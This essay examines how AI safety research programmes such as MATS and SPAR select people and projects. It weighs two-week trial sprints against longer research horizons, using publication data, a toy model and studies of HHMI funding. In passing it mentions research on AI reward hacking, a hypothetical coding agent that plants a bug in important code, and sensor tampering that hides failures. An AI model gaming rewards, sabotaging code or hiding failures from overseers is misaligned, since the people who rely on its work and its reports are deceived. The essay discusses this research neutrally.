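In Anthropic's stream at MATS, mentors admit fellows before projects are assigned. When the programme starts, researchers pitch projects to the fellows, who have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. From the second week, each fellow works on an assigned project led by the researcher who pitched it. In summer 2026, when the stream also included mentors from other organisations, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects.

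No fellow's place depends on the trial week, so a fellow who discovers that a project needs data nobody has can say so and try another. But a week allows for only the crudest tests, and she can't judge from a pitch how much the researcher has left out. The autumn 2026 programme lasts 10 weeks, which leaves nine for the project. This is often too short to finish a paper, and fellows in the stream frequently receive funding and supervision afterwards to complete the work. Some other MATS mentors allow no trial and assign the direction themselves.

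SPAR, another mentorship programme, publishes a list of projects that mentors have already written. The description of one spring 2026 project gives both the method, finding a model's internal signatures of deception and power-seeking, and the product, a "neural circuit breaker" that halts the model when they appear. Another calls for comparing three to five regulatory regimes. In such cases the mentor has done any exploring before the participant arrives. Other projects are more open. For example, Katja Grace of AI Impacts offered data from several rounds of a survey about AI for a participant to explore.

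By the earlier calculation, this works well if nearly all the mentors' ideas are good. If only half are, the participant would benefit from testing the idea for a week before agreeing to the rest. She also gets no practice in choosing a problem.

In August 2026, MATS launched a Residency of 6 to 24 months with no sprint or early gate. It selects up to 30 experienced researchers a year based on their past work, followed by an interview or a paid work test. MATS explains that the foundational problems it has in mind often take years of concentrated effort, and that residents should be able to take risks "without fear of unconventional outcomes". The first residents start in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

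| Programme | Trial before committing | What the trial decides | Time for the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's stream at MATS | Two-week sprint in pairs | Mainly who is admitted | 12 weeks, often with an extension |
| Anthropic's stream at MATS | About one week | Which project each fellow prefers | About nine weeks in autumn 2026, often with an extension |
| SPAR | None by design, since mentors write the projects | Nothing | Varies |
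| MATS Residency | None; an interview or work test | Nothing about the project | 6 to 24 months |

An experienced researcher's track record can take the place of a sprint, but a newcomer doesn't have one, so the sprint is partly a way for her to create it.

### One sprint for two decisions

Nanda uses the sprint to decide who will get 12 weeks of supervision. The result is also evidence about whether the idea is worth 12 weeks, though a pair may work carefully on a question that yields nothing, or find a large effect by luck despite careless work.

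An invented example shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose that half of the variation in sprint results comes from researchers' ability and half from whether their idea happened to work, that both follow a bell curve, and that everyone works alone. Nanda admits the eight people with the best results out of 32. On average, about five of the eight most able researchers will get in, and the other three will lose their places to people with luckier ideas. Judging everyone on two such projects instead of one would raise that average only to about five and a half.

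Participants can see this too, and they have a reason to choose a project that will look good after two weeks. That may be a bold project, because with one place for every four people, a sound but ordinary result may not be enough. If an ordinary project gives a pair a 25 per cent chance of admission, and a bold one has a 40 per cent chance of producing something striking enough to get them in, they should choose the bold one. But an idea that would show nothing readable before week six has almost no chance in a two-week sprint, however important it is. The gate therefore favours quick questions over slow ones, which is a narrower criticism than the general claim that short cycles make research shallow.

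The gate also changes what people do halfway through. If a pair finds on the sixth of ten working days that its idea is probably wrong, dropping it leaves only four days to produce something else, so the pair is tempted to keep the idea, run a few more variations and put the best plot at the top of the report.

Several features of Nanda's stream reduce the problem. Participants can test ideas during the three preparatory weeks, when they lose little by dropping one. Nanda has also seen a 12-hour task from each applicant, so he needn't judge anyone solely on a pair's joint result. He looks for scepticism and good decisions in those tasks as well as technical skill, and if he reads the sprint reports the same way, a well-argued negative result can do well. He also gives applicants a long list of suggested problems, which makes them less likely to pick a topic only because it looks impressive.

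The alternative, judging people on their applications, hasn't worked very well either. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, all the application data together accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. These figures overstate how well applications predict ratings, because the analysis fitted its formula to the same people whose ratings it was predicting. MATS also had applicants take a standard coding test, whose scores helped predict who got in but not how mentors later rated them. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, since only admitted applicants receive ratings and they are all fairly strong. Still, Si and colleagues found a similar result for research ideas, which reviewers were bad at judging before anyone had tried them.

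It is unknown whether a sprint predicts any better. Some indirect evidence comes from *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, which follows 23 of Nanda's trainees who were also in MATS's regular selection for summer 2026. That process scored applicants centrally on their written materials, and 14 of the 23 fell below the cut-off. At least one stream still ranked 8 of those 14 among the people it wanted. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* attributes most of those rankings to Nanda's own process, so they are mostly not independent evidence in favour of work trials. The results do show that the two methods pick different people, but mentors had not yet rated anyone from that cohort when the analysis appeared, so it couldn't show which method had picked better.

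### What becomes of the sprint projects

The decision about people doesn't have to settle what happens to their projects. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) published *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, a report on their sprint, on 1 January 2026, two months after the sprint ended. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's internals, so they have to rely on what the model writes and does.

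Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh, who led the work together, planned to keep studying why models misbehave, but not to investigate the same test environments further. They also published a second project from the same MATS cohort, with the same two advisers. It starts from an imagined case in which an AI company catches its own coding agent planting a bug in important code. The pair seems to have kept working together after the sprint project stopped. This is encouraging for anyone worried about the incentives, since a participant who chose a topic because it would show results in two weeks need not be stuck with it for the next 12.

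Other pairs have continued with the same question. Caples, Nainani and colleagues describe *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, posted on 10 January 2025, as an interim report that continues a sprint from Nanda's training phase. They were looking for circuits, small sets of a model's components that together produce some behaviour. Earlier methods needed a sparse autoencoder for every layer, which takes a lot of training when the model is large. Caples and colleagues placed autoencoders only at intervals, and learned which of their features to keep and which to switch off. They report that this finds circuits much more effectively than older methods that score each feature and keep those above a threshold. A sprint can test this sort of idea well because the new method can be scored against existing ones.

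Participants who aren't admitted to the stream can still continue a good project, though with less supervision than the admitted pairs get. After the sprint for the summer 2025 cohort, Nanda helped 8 to 10 of the participants he had turned down to write papers based on their sprint projects. Five unadmitted participants, possibly including some of the same people, found other mentors within MATS. Arthur Conmy, an alumnus who now mentors his own stream, interviews sprint participants whom Nanda can't take.

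These cases show that a sprint can lead to published work, but not how often it does, because people seldom write posts about two weeks of work that produced no useful results.

### Counting papers

By August 2025, Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers over three years and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS. He said that everyone who had recently completed the research phase had published a paper at a leading machine learning conference as joint first author. According to MATS's page *Neel Nanda*, he has now worked with about 60 people. MATS reports that the whole programme has produced more than 215 publications in four years and that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

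*Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports publications by cohort and lists people who stayed for the extension separately from those who left after the main programme.

| Cohort | At least one publication, main programme only | At least one publication, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 |
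| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 |

In every cohort, a larger share of those who stayed for the extension had published than of those who left. Across all four cohorts, the shares were 75 and 59 per cent. The extension may have helped people finish papers, but MATS chose who stayed partly for their promise, so the gap could have appeared even if the extension made no difference. The figures in the last row are lower mainly because the winter 2026 cohort had only just finished and papers take time to appear. Of its 87 members, 12 had published.

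At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors thought that 77 per cent of the participants they evaluated could have a first-author paper at a top conference within a year. About two years later, 33 of the 51 people in the table's first row, or 65 per cent, had at least one publication of any kind. The forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, because mentors were judging what people could do, and some may have gone into jobs where they don't publish. But a mentor's confidence at the end of a programme shouldn't be treated as an outcome.

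None of these counts shows what participants would have done without the programme. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, and anyone selected from that many applicants has a fair chance of publishing anyway. When MATS asked the winter 2023–24 cohort what they would otherwise have done, 24 per cent said independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13 per cent said alignment research with one. Surveying alumni afterwards doesn't settle the question either. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, and cautions that successful alumni were more likely to answer and that the credit they give MATS is their own opinion.

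MATS could get closer to an answer by following the people on its waiting list who never got a place and comparing them with the admitted applicants whom the streams had ranked lowest. The waiting list had about 63 people in summer 2026. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between publication rates of 60 and 80 per cent, MATS would need about 80 people in each group, which might take two or three cohorts. Nanda's stream is too small for this, since comparing the four people just above the cutoff with the four just below it, at two rounds a year, would take ten years. He would also learn only whether the research phase helps. To find out whether the sprint helps, he would have to admit some people to it at random.

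## The objection that short cycles favour shallow questions

Anyone who runs two-week trials accepts that some good ideas will fail them. Critics of short cycles worry that the trials will mostly remove deep questions, meaning those whose answers would matter a great deal but which give little readable evidence in their first weeks. Shallow questions yield results within weeks, but their answers change little. If the critics are right, a field can learn less even as it publishes more.

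No single critic sets out the whole argument, but their points fit together like this:

1. Some important questions give no readable evidence within weeks.
2. Checkpoints reward whatever researchers can read within weeks.
3. Researchers foresee this and choose their questions accordingly.
4. The neglected questions are worth more, because a few breakthroughs carry much of the value of research.
5. Nobody else in the field makes up for the neglect.

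Google DeepMind raised a version of this objection to its own advice and acknowledged that it might be true. Members of the team disagree about how much undirected work there should be, but they agree that ideally some of the field would do it.

### Questions with nothing to show after two weeks

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, criticised the team's approach in a comment on its post. He objects to choosing research by its theory of change (an account of how the work would lead to a good outcome) or by whether it will prove useful within ten years. He expects such reasoning to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He thinks it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution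 would change the world, first with the theory in hand and then before inventing it.

This argument concerns forecasting what a discovery will be good for, so a researcher could accept all of it and still check every two weeks whether she is learning anything. DeepMind doesn't ask explorers for a theory of change until the time box ends, when they also need a proxy task. But a young Darwin who had to name a proxy task after two weeks might well have moved on to something else. The team accepts that theories of change matter less to someone who simply wants to understand networks, but it would still have her test her insights on an objective task.

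David Bau, who leads an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, answered the same post with another historical example in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). He recounts how Galileo improved the telescope and showed it to the Venetian Senate, which doubled his salary because the telescope could spot distant ships. Galileo then pointed it at the sky for no practical reason. A reader objected that Galileo had long struggled with the major scientific disputes of his time and hoped the telescope would help settle them. Bau agreed and edited the piece. Another reader suggested that Galileo was curious about the planets because he could finally get definite answers about them.

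In January 1610, Galileo needed about a week of observations to conclude that the points of light beside Jupiter were circling it. Nobody could have predicted how valuable the discovery would be, but the evidence would have fitted easily inside a two-week time box. His case therefore supports the claim that breakthroughs are hard to foresee, but it is weak evidence that they take a long time to show results.

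In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, offers a better candidate: eliciting latent knowledge. This is the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, even when something has tampered with the sensors people would use to check. If the tampering hides every failure, researchers can't try a solution, see whether it worked and improve it. Wentworth describes a newcomer who reaches this difficulty and sees no place to start. The newcomer would have nothing to show a colleague after two weeks, and might still have nothing after two months.

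The DeepMind team replies that long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter steps, and compares basic science without clear milestones to "fumbling in the dark". Some of the best support for this view comes from Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI who opposes the team's change of direction. He argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should still try to understand neural networks completely. He concedes that this may be impossible, but thinks the work gives researchers surprisingly good feedback.

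In 2022, researchers explained one simple language model behaviour using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and it left out another class of components entirely. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and someone can often understand such a circuit fully in a day. To check a circuit, the team replaces the activations of everything outside it with their averages and tests whether the model still performs. Gao acknowledges that the comparison somewhat favours the newer work, because his team trains new models that are easier to interpret, while the earlier researchers had to study an existing one.

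Even a goal that may be decades away can therefore have a score that improves within a project, but choosing the score is difficult. Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone has thought of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. DeepMind would prefer to judge ambitious work by what it lets people do, because its own scores on sparse autoencoders rose for months while the team learned little from them. Gao's measure seems better than those scores, since a smaller circuit that still accounts for the behaviour is easier to understand. However, a tiny circuit in a specially trained model may be little evidence about a large commercial model.

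DeepMind suggests trying a series of two-week approaches to the same hard problem. This works if each approach succeeds or fails quickly, even though the whole problem takes a year. Casademunt and Juang could score every attempt on a fixed task, so their question was not deep in the sense used here. Wentworth's newcomer has no such task, so she could spend four time boxes on four ways of thinking about sensor tampering and still not know which had gone best.

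Whether a question gives readable evidence also depends on the researcher's skill. Wentworth reports that people with roughly the skill of a physics postdoc tend to see ways to start on problems where most newcomers see none. A good supervisor may help in the same way. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan point out in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor should have an immediate sense of how promising it is, so a student can get feedback every week. Si and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for caution, because experts' scores for ideas on paper barely predicted how the projects turned out. But a mentor who sees the work every week has more to go on than a proposal.

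### What a checkpoint rewards

Which projects are favoured at a checkpoint depends on whether researchers ask "what have you produced?" or "what do you now know about this problem?"

Wentworth illustrates the difference with two invented newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months at MATS or on a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge. She learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she has made no progress, and moves into technical governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets some toy results and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on, and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing to solve any problem that stands in the way of alignment, but that is very hard to measure, while everyone can see that he has results.

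A checkpoint that asked what each had learned might rate Alice above Bob. But this would protect her career more than her question, because having no idea how to begin is still a sensible reason to stop working on it. One later reviewer of Wentworth's essay argued that much of what he complains about is correct prioritisation of problems that people can work on. Wentworth allows that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, but argues that the field would drift towards them whether or not they are.

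Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, makes a related complaint about DeepMind's proxy tasks. The essay describes two scoreboards, one for whether researchers learned something real about how a model works and another for whether a method improved a chosen measure, such as how often the model deceives people. Work on a model's internals is slow and expensive, yet on the second scoreboard it competes with simple methods that ignore the internals. Only research that beats those methods survives, whether or not it taught anyone anything, and eventually "the metric moved" becomes the only kind of progress people recognise. Yogesh fears that interpretability researchers will improve the measure more slowly than pure engineers and be too constrained to do real science, and advises them to commit to one aim or the other.

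One of the essay's examples is a method that uses a language model to describe another model's activations in words. Its inventors acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the describing model might infer things the activation doesn't contain. Such a method could do well on a safety benchmark and still mislead people about what the model being described was thinking.

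DeepMind partly answers this objection by not requiring projects about understanding to beat simpler methods, so those projects can be judged on Yogesh's first scoreboard at the checkpoint. But the team expects few safety projects to be of this kind, so most will still face the comparison that worries Yogesh. The complaint also has little to do with the two-week limit, because judging projects only by the metric after two years would filter out the same work.

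Gao describes a bias against rigour that affects even research aimed purely at understanding. A stricter test makes a circuit harder to find, but the finished circuit looks no more impressive than one that passed a weaker test, so nobody wants to write that paper. He thinks the field should fix this by giving much more credit for rigour. Two-week checkpoints probably make the problem worse, because a researcher who spends the two weeks making her test stricter may end up with a less attractive plot than she started with.

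A two-week checkpoint still helps researchers who would otherwise theorise for a year. *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* describes researchers who stay abstract and never turn their ideas into anything measurable, and others who start measuring too early, with whatever improvised measure is at hand. The checkpoint pushes both groups towards measurement, so it harms those who already tend to measure the wrong thing.

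### Whether researchers plan for the checkpoint

The objection doesn't depend on researchers being calculating. Neither Alice nor Bob chose a problem with a review in mind, and Alice's question still loses its researcher. Researchers who do think ahead to the review will pass over deep questions before anyone has spent even two weeks on them. They have most reason to do this when their own place is at stake, as it is at a fellowship gate.

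Nobody has tested whether short fellowships make newcomers' questions shallower. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* examined 17 programmes, most of them shorter than six months, and found that none had published a comparison group or any follow-up of rejected applicants, although at least $70 million has gone into such programmes.

People also avoid hard questions for reasons unrelated to deadlines. Carol, another of Wentworth's invented newcomers, starts to think about how to manage without reliable sensors, sees no way to make progress, and turns back to an easier problem. She finds a justification only afterwards, such as that the easier version will still be useful. Wentworth thinks that in most cases she never considers whether it helps, because the people around her treat her work as valuable. Extending her time box from two weeks to two years would not change this, because she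 gives up on the hard problem within seconds.

If checkpoints were the main cause of shallow choices, people without them, such as doctoral students, should choose deeper questions. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, and his colleagues recommend a PhD to people who want to become research leads, who develop their own agendas. In their post, which mostly gives his opinions, Gleave writes that a PhD brings three to five years of nearly guaranteed funding, enough to try two or more ambitious and risky agendas. Each agenda could therefore get a year and a half or more. Short fellowships and most research jobs don't offer anything like this.

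But Gleave also says that a lot of students waste the opportunity on safe, incremental work. If he is right, long funding allows deep work but doesn't ensure it. The pressure to publish can also reward readable results, much as a checkpoint does. Gleave adds that a PhD trains people very well to predict whether a project will work but does very little to teach them to judge whether the result matters for safety. A student could therefore spend two years on a slow question that isn't important.

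One commenter on the post objected more strongly, arguing that many PhDs teach bad research methods and obscure writing, and sometimes give students an incentive to commit fraud. Gleave sympathised with much of this, but in his experience doctoral training reliably teaches people to compare against a baseline, repeat runs and report uncertainty. He often finds these practices missing from AI safety research by people without close mentoring. Both accounts rest on personal experience, and better evidence about long horizons has to come from studies of funding in other sciences.

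Gleave mentions in passing that working without a mentor may be only a modest disadvantage in mechanistic interpretability, because experiments there give fast feedback. The two-week rule also comes mainly from interpretability, where relatively few questions take long to produce interpretable results, so it will probably do more harm when people apply it to theoretical work.

### What a trial does to a mix of deep and quick ideas

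The earlier calculation for a two-week trial can show how large the bias might be. As before, one idea in five is good, a full project takes 12 weeks including the trial, and 20 per cent of poor ideas pass. Now suppose that half of the good ideas concern deep questions, and that only 20 per cent of these pass the trial, compared with 80 per cent of the other, "quick" good ideas.

Out of every 100 ideas, eight of the ten good, quick ones pass, as do two of the ten good, deep ones and 16 of the 80 poor ones. The researcher continues with these 26 ideas, so she spends an average of 2 + 0.26 × 10 = 4.6 weeks on each idea she tries. Deep projects make up 20 per cent of the good projects she pursues, down from 50 per cent of the good ideas she started with, even though she never intended to avoid deep questions.

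Whether this is a bad bargain depends on how much more a deep success is worth. Let a quick success count as 1 and a deep success as *v*. With the trial, the researcher produces

(0.08 + 0.02*v*) / 4.6

units of value per week. If she commits to every idea without a trial, each takes 12 weeks and she produces

(0.1 + 0.1*v*) / 12.

The two weekly yields are equal when 12 × (0.08 + 0.02*v*) = 4.6 × (0.1 + 0.1*v*), or 0.96 + 0.24*v* = 0.46 + 0.46*v*, which gives *v* = 0.50/0.22, or about 2.3. Above that, she would do better without trials. For example, if a deep success is worth five quick ones, blind commitment yields 0.050 a week and the trial yields 0.039.

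The threshold is very sensitive to how many good deep ideas pass.

| Good deep ideas that look promising in the trial | Value of a deep success above which the trial loses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 quick successes |
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 2.3 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 40% or more | The trial never loses |

At 40 per cent, the researcher completes as many good deep projects per week as she would without a trial, and twice as many good quick ones, so the trial is better however valuable breakthroughs are. Deep questions do worse than quick ones in a two-week trial by definition. For the objection to hold, critics need to show that the gap is large, and nobody has measured it.

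The example's assumption that 12 weeks are enough to finish a deep project favours blind commitment. Suppose instead that deep projects take a year and that half of the poor ideas concern deep questions too. Someone who commits without a trial then spends a year on every poor deep idea. With a 20 per cent pass rate for good deep ideas, the threshold rises from 2.3 to about 7.7. Trials therefore save the most time on slow questions, even though they are also most likely to miss the value of those questions.

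### How much more a breakthrough is worth

Many scientists would value one breakthrough far above two or even eight ordinary successes. Christopher Potts of Stanford has watched several unfashionable topics in AI become central, including neural networks, text generation and reinforcement learning. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) says this has made him reluctant to dismiss anything, because he worries about steering people away from topics that later matter. He adds that people considered number theory irrelevant until modern encryption relied on it, and information theory irrelevant until digital communication relied on it.

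These are all success stories, as are Newton and Darwin. To estimate what a typical slow question is worth, one would also need to count the obscure fields that stayed obscure, which people rarely write essays about. The examples do suggest that a few results can outweigh thousands of others, but not that a four-week time box would have found them when a two-week one didn't, since it took centuries for number theory to be applied.

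In the exchange that followed Ngo's comment, Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, disagreed that progress depends so much on breakthroughs. He believes modest improvements account for the vast majority of progress in the world and can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Ngo clarified that he doesn't think everyone will die without a deep theory of intelligence. He wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and regards engineering without it as a gamble that can also do harm. Shah accepts that any single line of work might backfire but expects the total effect of engineering to be clearly good.

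Shah and Ngo in effect disagree about *v*, the value of a deep success relative to a quick one. If Shah is right that many partial measures add up, a deep success may be worth only a few quick ones, and two-week trials do little damage even at a 20 per cent pass rate. If Ngo is right that quick successes could help or harm, their average value could be close to zero, in which case *v* is very large and only the number of deep successes matters.

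Another commenter argued that curiosity drove much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about. An unexpected breakthrough in understanding intelligence could help people build more dangerous systems, so its large impact may be partly harmful. Ngo answered that AI researchers spent the field's first decades trying to understand cognition, and largely set this aside when deep learning gave them more measurable goals. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct in hindsight.

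When a result arrives also matters, particularly to a team like DeepMind's that prefers work that produces results early. In the example with 12-week projects, a deep result has to be worth about 2.3 quick ones to reach the threshold, or about 4.5 if there is an even chance that it will come too late to be useful. Gleave also takes timing into account when he assesses PhDs. He thinks a PhD takes about five years to be worthwhile, which makes it unattractive if transformative AI arrives within five years but leaves another five to contribute if it takes ten. A commenter on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* replied that if training triples the quality of someone's research, working for half as long may still be better, since any more than a doubling would make up for the lost time. The tripling is a guess, but the commenter considers it plausible because research output is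 so unequal.

DeepMind accepts that undirected curiosity has sometimes been highly fruitful. It regards the choice between undirected and more focused work as a problem of exploring versus exploiting. People who persist with a difficult direction for months may eventually succeed or may waste the time, and the hard part is knowing which ideas are great. DeepMind believes that researchers more often persist too long than too little, though this rests mainly on its own experience and Schulman disputes it. This belief doesn't contradict any of the five premises, but it adds the risk of wasted time as a consideration against longer cycles.

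### Who else works on the slow questions

A team that avoids deep questions does the field no harm if enough other people work on them, and this is part of DeepMind's case. DeepMind's team expects curiosity-driven basic science to attract more people than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. It therefore thinks the next researcher choosing what to work on should lean towards practical problems, though not everyone should.

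Wentworth believes nearly the opposite, that the large majority of people in AI safety already work on whatever is easy. Both claims could be true if most researchers follow their curiosity towards easy questions, which would leave few people on the deep ones. Neither side offers a count. DeepMind found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded.

Some institutions do support slower work. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes a research area of the Alignment Project, a programme run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), on how training shapes models' behaviour in new situations. The hoped-for results include impossibility proofs, which few people would expect to finish in a sprint. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* commits the company to finding the underlying science of how networks represent information, though a company that sells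 interpretability has a commercial reason to sound ambitious. Gao's team at OpenAI works on interpretable circuits. One reader of his essay was glad that OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing complementary approaches, though Gao replied that he spoke only for himself.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved the other way, joining DeepMind's in giving priority to work that should help within a year or two. Ngo considers mechanistic interpretability one of only two robustly good parts of AI safety, the other being agent foundations, which studies agency and goals mathematically. By his standards, the field has been losing deep work where it had most to offer. He also fears that the next generation will give up on fundamental progress before understanding what that means.

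DeepMind's advice is for the next researcher choosing what to work on, so it should change as people follow it. If half the field moves to proxy tasks, the next person may do more good by working on something else. To know when the advice should change, someone would have to track what the field is working on, which individual researchers are badly placed to do. Potts similarly says that if he preferred to improve models first and look for theories later, he would hope someone else was willing to take the opposite position.

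### Longer boxes, milestones and reserved time

A researcher who takes the objection seriously can still use trials. In the invented example, she can lengthen the trial, find an earlier sign of progress on deep questions, or exempt part of her time. This table shows what she could expect from ten years of full-time work, with 12-week projects throughout.

| Policy | Good quick projects | Good deep projects |
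|---|---|---|
| No trials | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Two-week trial, 20% of good deep ideas pass | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| Four-week trial, 50% of good deep ideas pass | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Two-week trial with a better milestone, 40% of good deep ideas pass | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Half her time on deep ideas without trials, half on quick ideas with them | 8.0 | 4.3 |

DeepMind allows longer boxes where feedback is slow, which answers the complaint that checkpoints come too early, provided the extra weeks make deep ideas easier to recognise. If doubling the box raises the pass rate for deep ideas from 20 to 50 per cent, as in the table, the longer trial is better once a deep success is worth more than about 1.3 quick ones. If the pass rate stays at 20 per cent, the researcher only spends longer on each idea she rejects. She might start with two weeks and decide in advance which kinds of question get four.

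A milestone is an intermediate result that would raise her confidence in a slow project, such as a circuit half the size of the last one that still accounts for the same behaviour. In the table, it does better than the longer box because it takes no extra time. But the table assumes that poor ideas still pass only 20 per cent of the time. If the milestone is so easy that 40 per cent of them reach it, she completes only 3.3 good deep projects and 6.5 good quick ones in ten years. For theoretical questions, she may have to accept a milestone that isn't an experiment, such as stating the problem precisely enough that a colleague can attack it, proving a special case, or showing that a tempting approach can't work. Alice could have met such a milestone, since she finished with a good understanding of why her problem was hard.

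In the last row of the table, the researcher sorts her ideas into quick and deep before she starts, and gives the deep ones a full 12 weeks without a trial. She gets as many deep successes as she would by never running trials, and nearly twice as many quick ones. The figures assume that one idea in five is good in both groups and that she can tell the groups apart. She can often do this by asking what she would expect to see after two weeks if the idea were right. If she can describe a plot, she can run a trial. She has to answer before the work begins, because anyone whose quick project is failing will be tempted to reclassify it as deep.

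Reserving time is harder for someone who can spare only Schulman's day a week. A 12-week project has 60 working days, so at that rate it takes more than a year, and the models she is studying may be obsolete by the end. A team of five can instead let one member work full-time on a slow question while the others keep to two-week boxes. That member must not be judged against colleagues who have something to show every two weeks, and a newcomer may need a different employer or a PhD to get that protection. The rest of the team should still hear about the work regularly, and the end date should be set in advance so that somebody has to decide after 12 weeks or a year whether to continue.

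## What studies of other research and innovation show about short and long horizons

Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of time boxes in alignment research. The closest evidence comes from studies of biologists, product developers, start-up founders and volunteers playing a business game. Their conditions resembled parts of the practice, though none of them worked in two-week boxes.

Comparisons of short and long horizons should separate how long people can work before a review, what they lose if they fail it, how strictly reviewers apply their criteria, and how clear those criteria are beforehand. These often change together. A biologist on a three-year grant may lose her laboratory if she fails her review. An alignment researcher with a permanent job and two-week time boxes faces 78 reviews in the same period, but if an idea fails, she keeps her salary and starts on another. If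 biologists on short grants are cautious, the reason may be the threat to their laboratories, in which case the finding has little bearing on the alignment researcher. It has more bearing on a newcomer whose two-week sprint decides whether she gets a fellowship place.

### Five-year appointments and three-year grants

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared life scientists supported by two American funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, appoints scientists, usually for five years, and typically renews the appointment at least once. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, typically funds a specific project for three years and is much less forgiving of failure at renewal.

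The HHMI group was 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group was 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed other grants, especially from NIH, to continue their research. HHMI had not chosen its appointees at random, and they were already doing exceptionally well. Azoulay and colleagues therefore gave more weight to prize winners with similar records, left out 49 scientists who had no good match, and compared how each group's output changed.

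In the preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent, and of papers among the most cited 1 per cent by 97 per cent. The second figure is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of about 23 to 215 per cent, and a simpler version of the comparison gave 44 per cent. HHMI investigators also published about a third more flops, meaning papers that ranked lower for citations than anything they had written before their appointment. If HHMI had merely picked better scientists, they would probably have had fewer flops, so the increase suggests that appointees took more risks.

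For three years after the appointments, the two groups published at similar rates, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A comparison made when a typical NIH grant runs out would have shown no benefit from the longer appointments. This supports the first premise of the objection to short cycles, that some valuable work produces little at first. In biology, though, part of the delay may come from practical changes such as moving from yeast to mice. When Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former investigators about the delay, some said they had waited for their first renewal before trying anything new, while others had been eager to start at once.

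Azoulay and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference came from the extra years. HHMI investigators also had more money, better feedback and more freedom to change direction, and per dollar they did not publish more papers than scientists with NIH funding. The selection committee may have chosen people who were about to branch out anyway. Everyone in the study had an outstanding record, so the results may not hold for ordinary scientists, let alone newcomers.

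Researchers with five-year appointments can still change ideas during that time. HHMI funds "people, not projects", so its investigators can quickly move money and staff away from an approach that isn't working. NIH applicants have to plan experiments far ahead and have little room to change course before the next grant. In this respect, an alignment researcher who has a secure job and drops weak ideas after two weeks is more like an HHMI investigator than an NIH grantee.

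Azoulay and colleagues begin with the story of Mario Capecchi, who asked NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway. He later wrote that his funding would have ended if he had not got strong data in time. He had the data within four years, and he shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. People tell this story because it ended well, so it is no guide to how often such gambles succeed. But it does show that he needed both the four years and the freedom to move his effort between projects.

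### What it costs to fail

Among the HHMI investigators that Azoulay and colleagues studied, 15.5 per cent lost their appointments at the first review, and 28 per cent of those who remained lost theirs at the second. A scientist's publications predicted the outcome of the second review but not of the first. Anyone who lost an appointment received two more years of funding while looking for other support. Early failure therefore had fairly mild consequences, but lasting success still mattered for keeping an appointment.

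Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested this combination in a laboratory with 379 participants, whom they randomly assigned to different terms. In the main experiment, players ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district. The school was the most profitable location, but a player who moved there had to make large changes to at least two other choices before earning as much as the old strategy would have.

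| Terms | Players | Choices of a new location in the first ten rounds | Players who ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten rounds if profits are too low | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payment if the game ends early | 78 | 59% | 65% |

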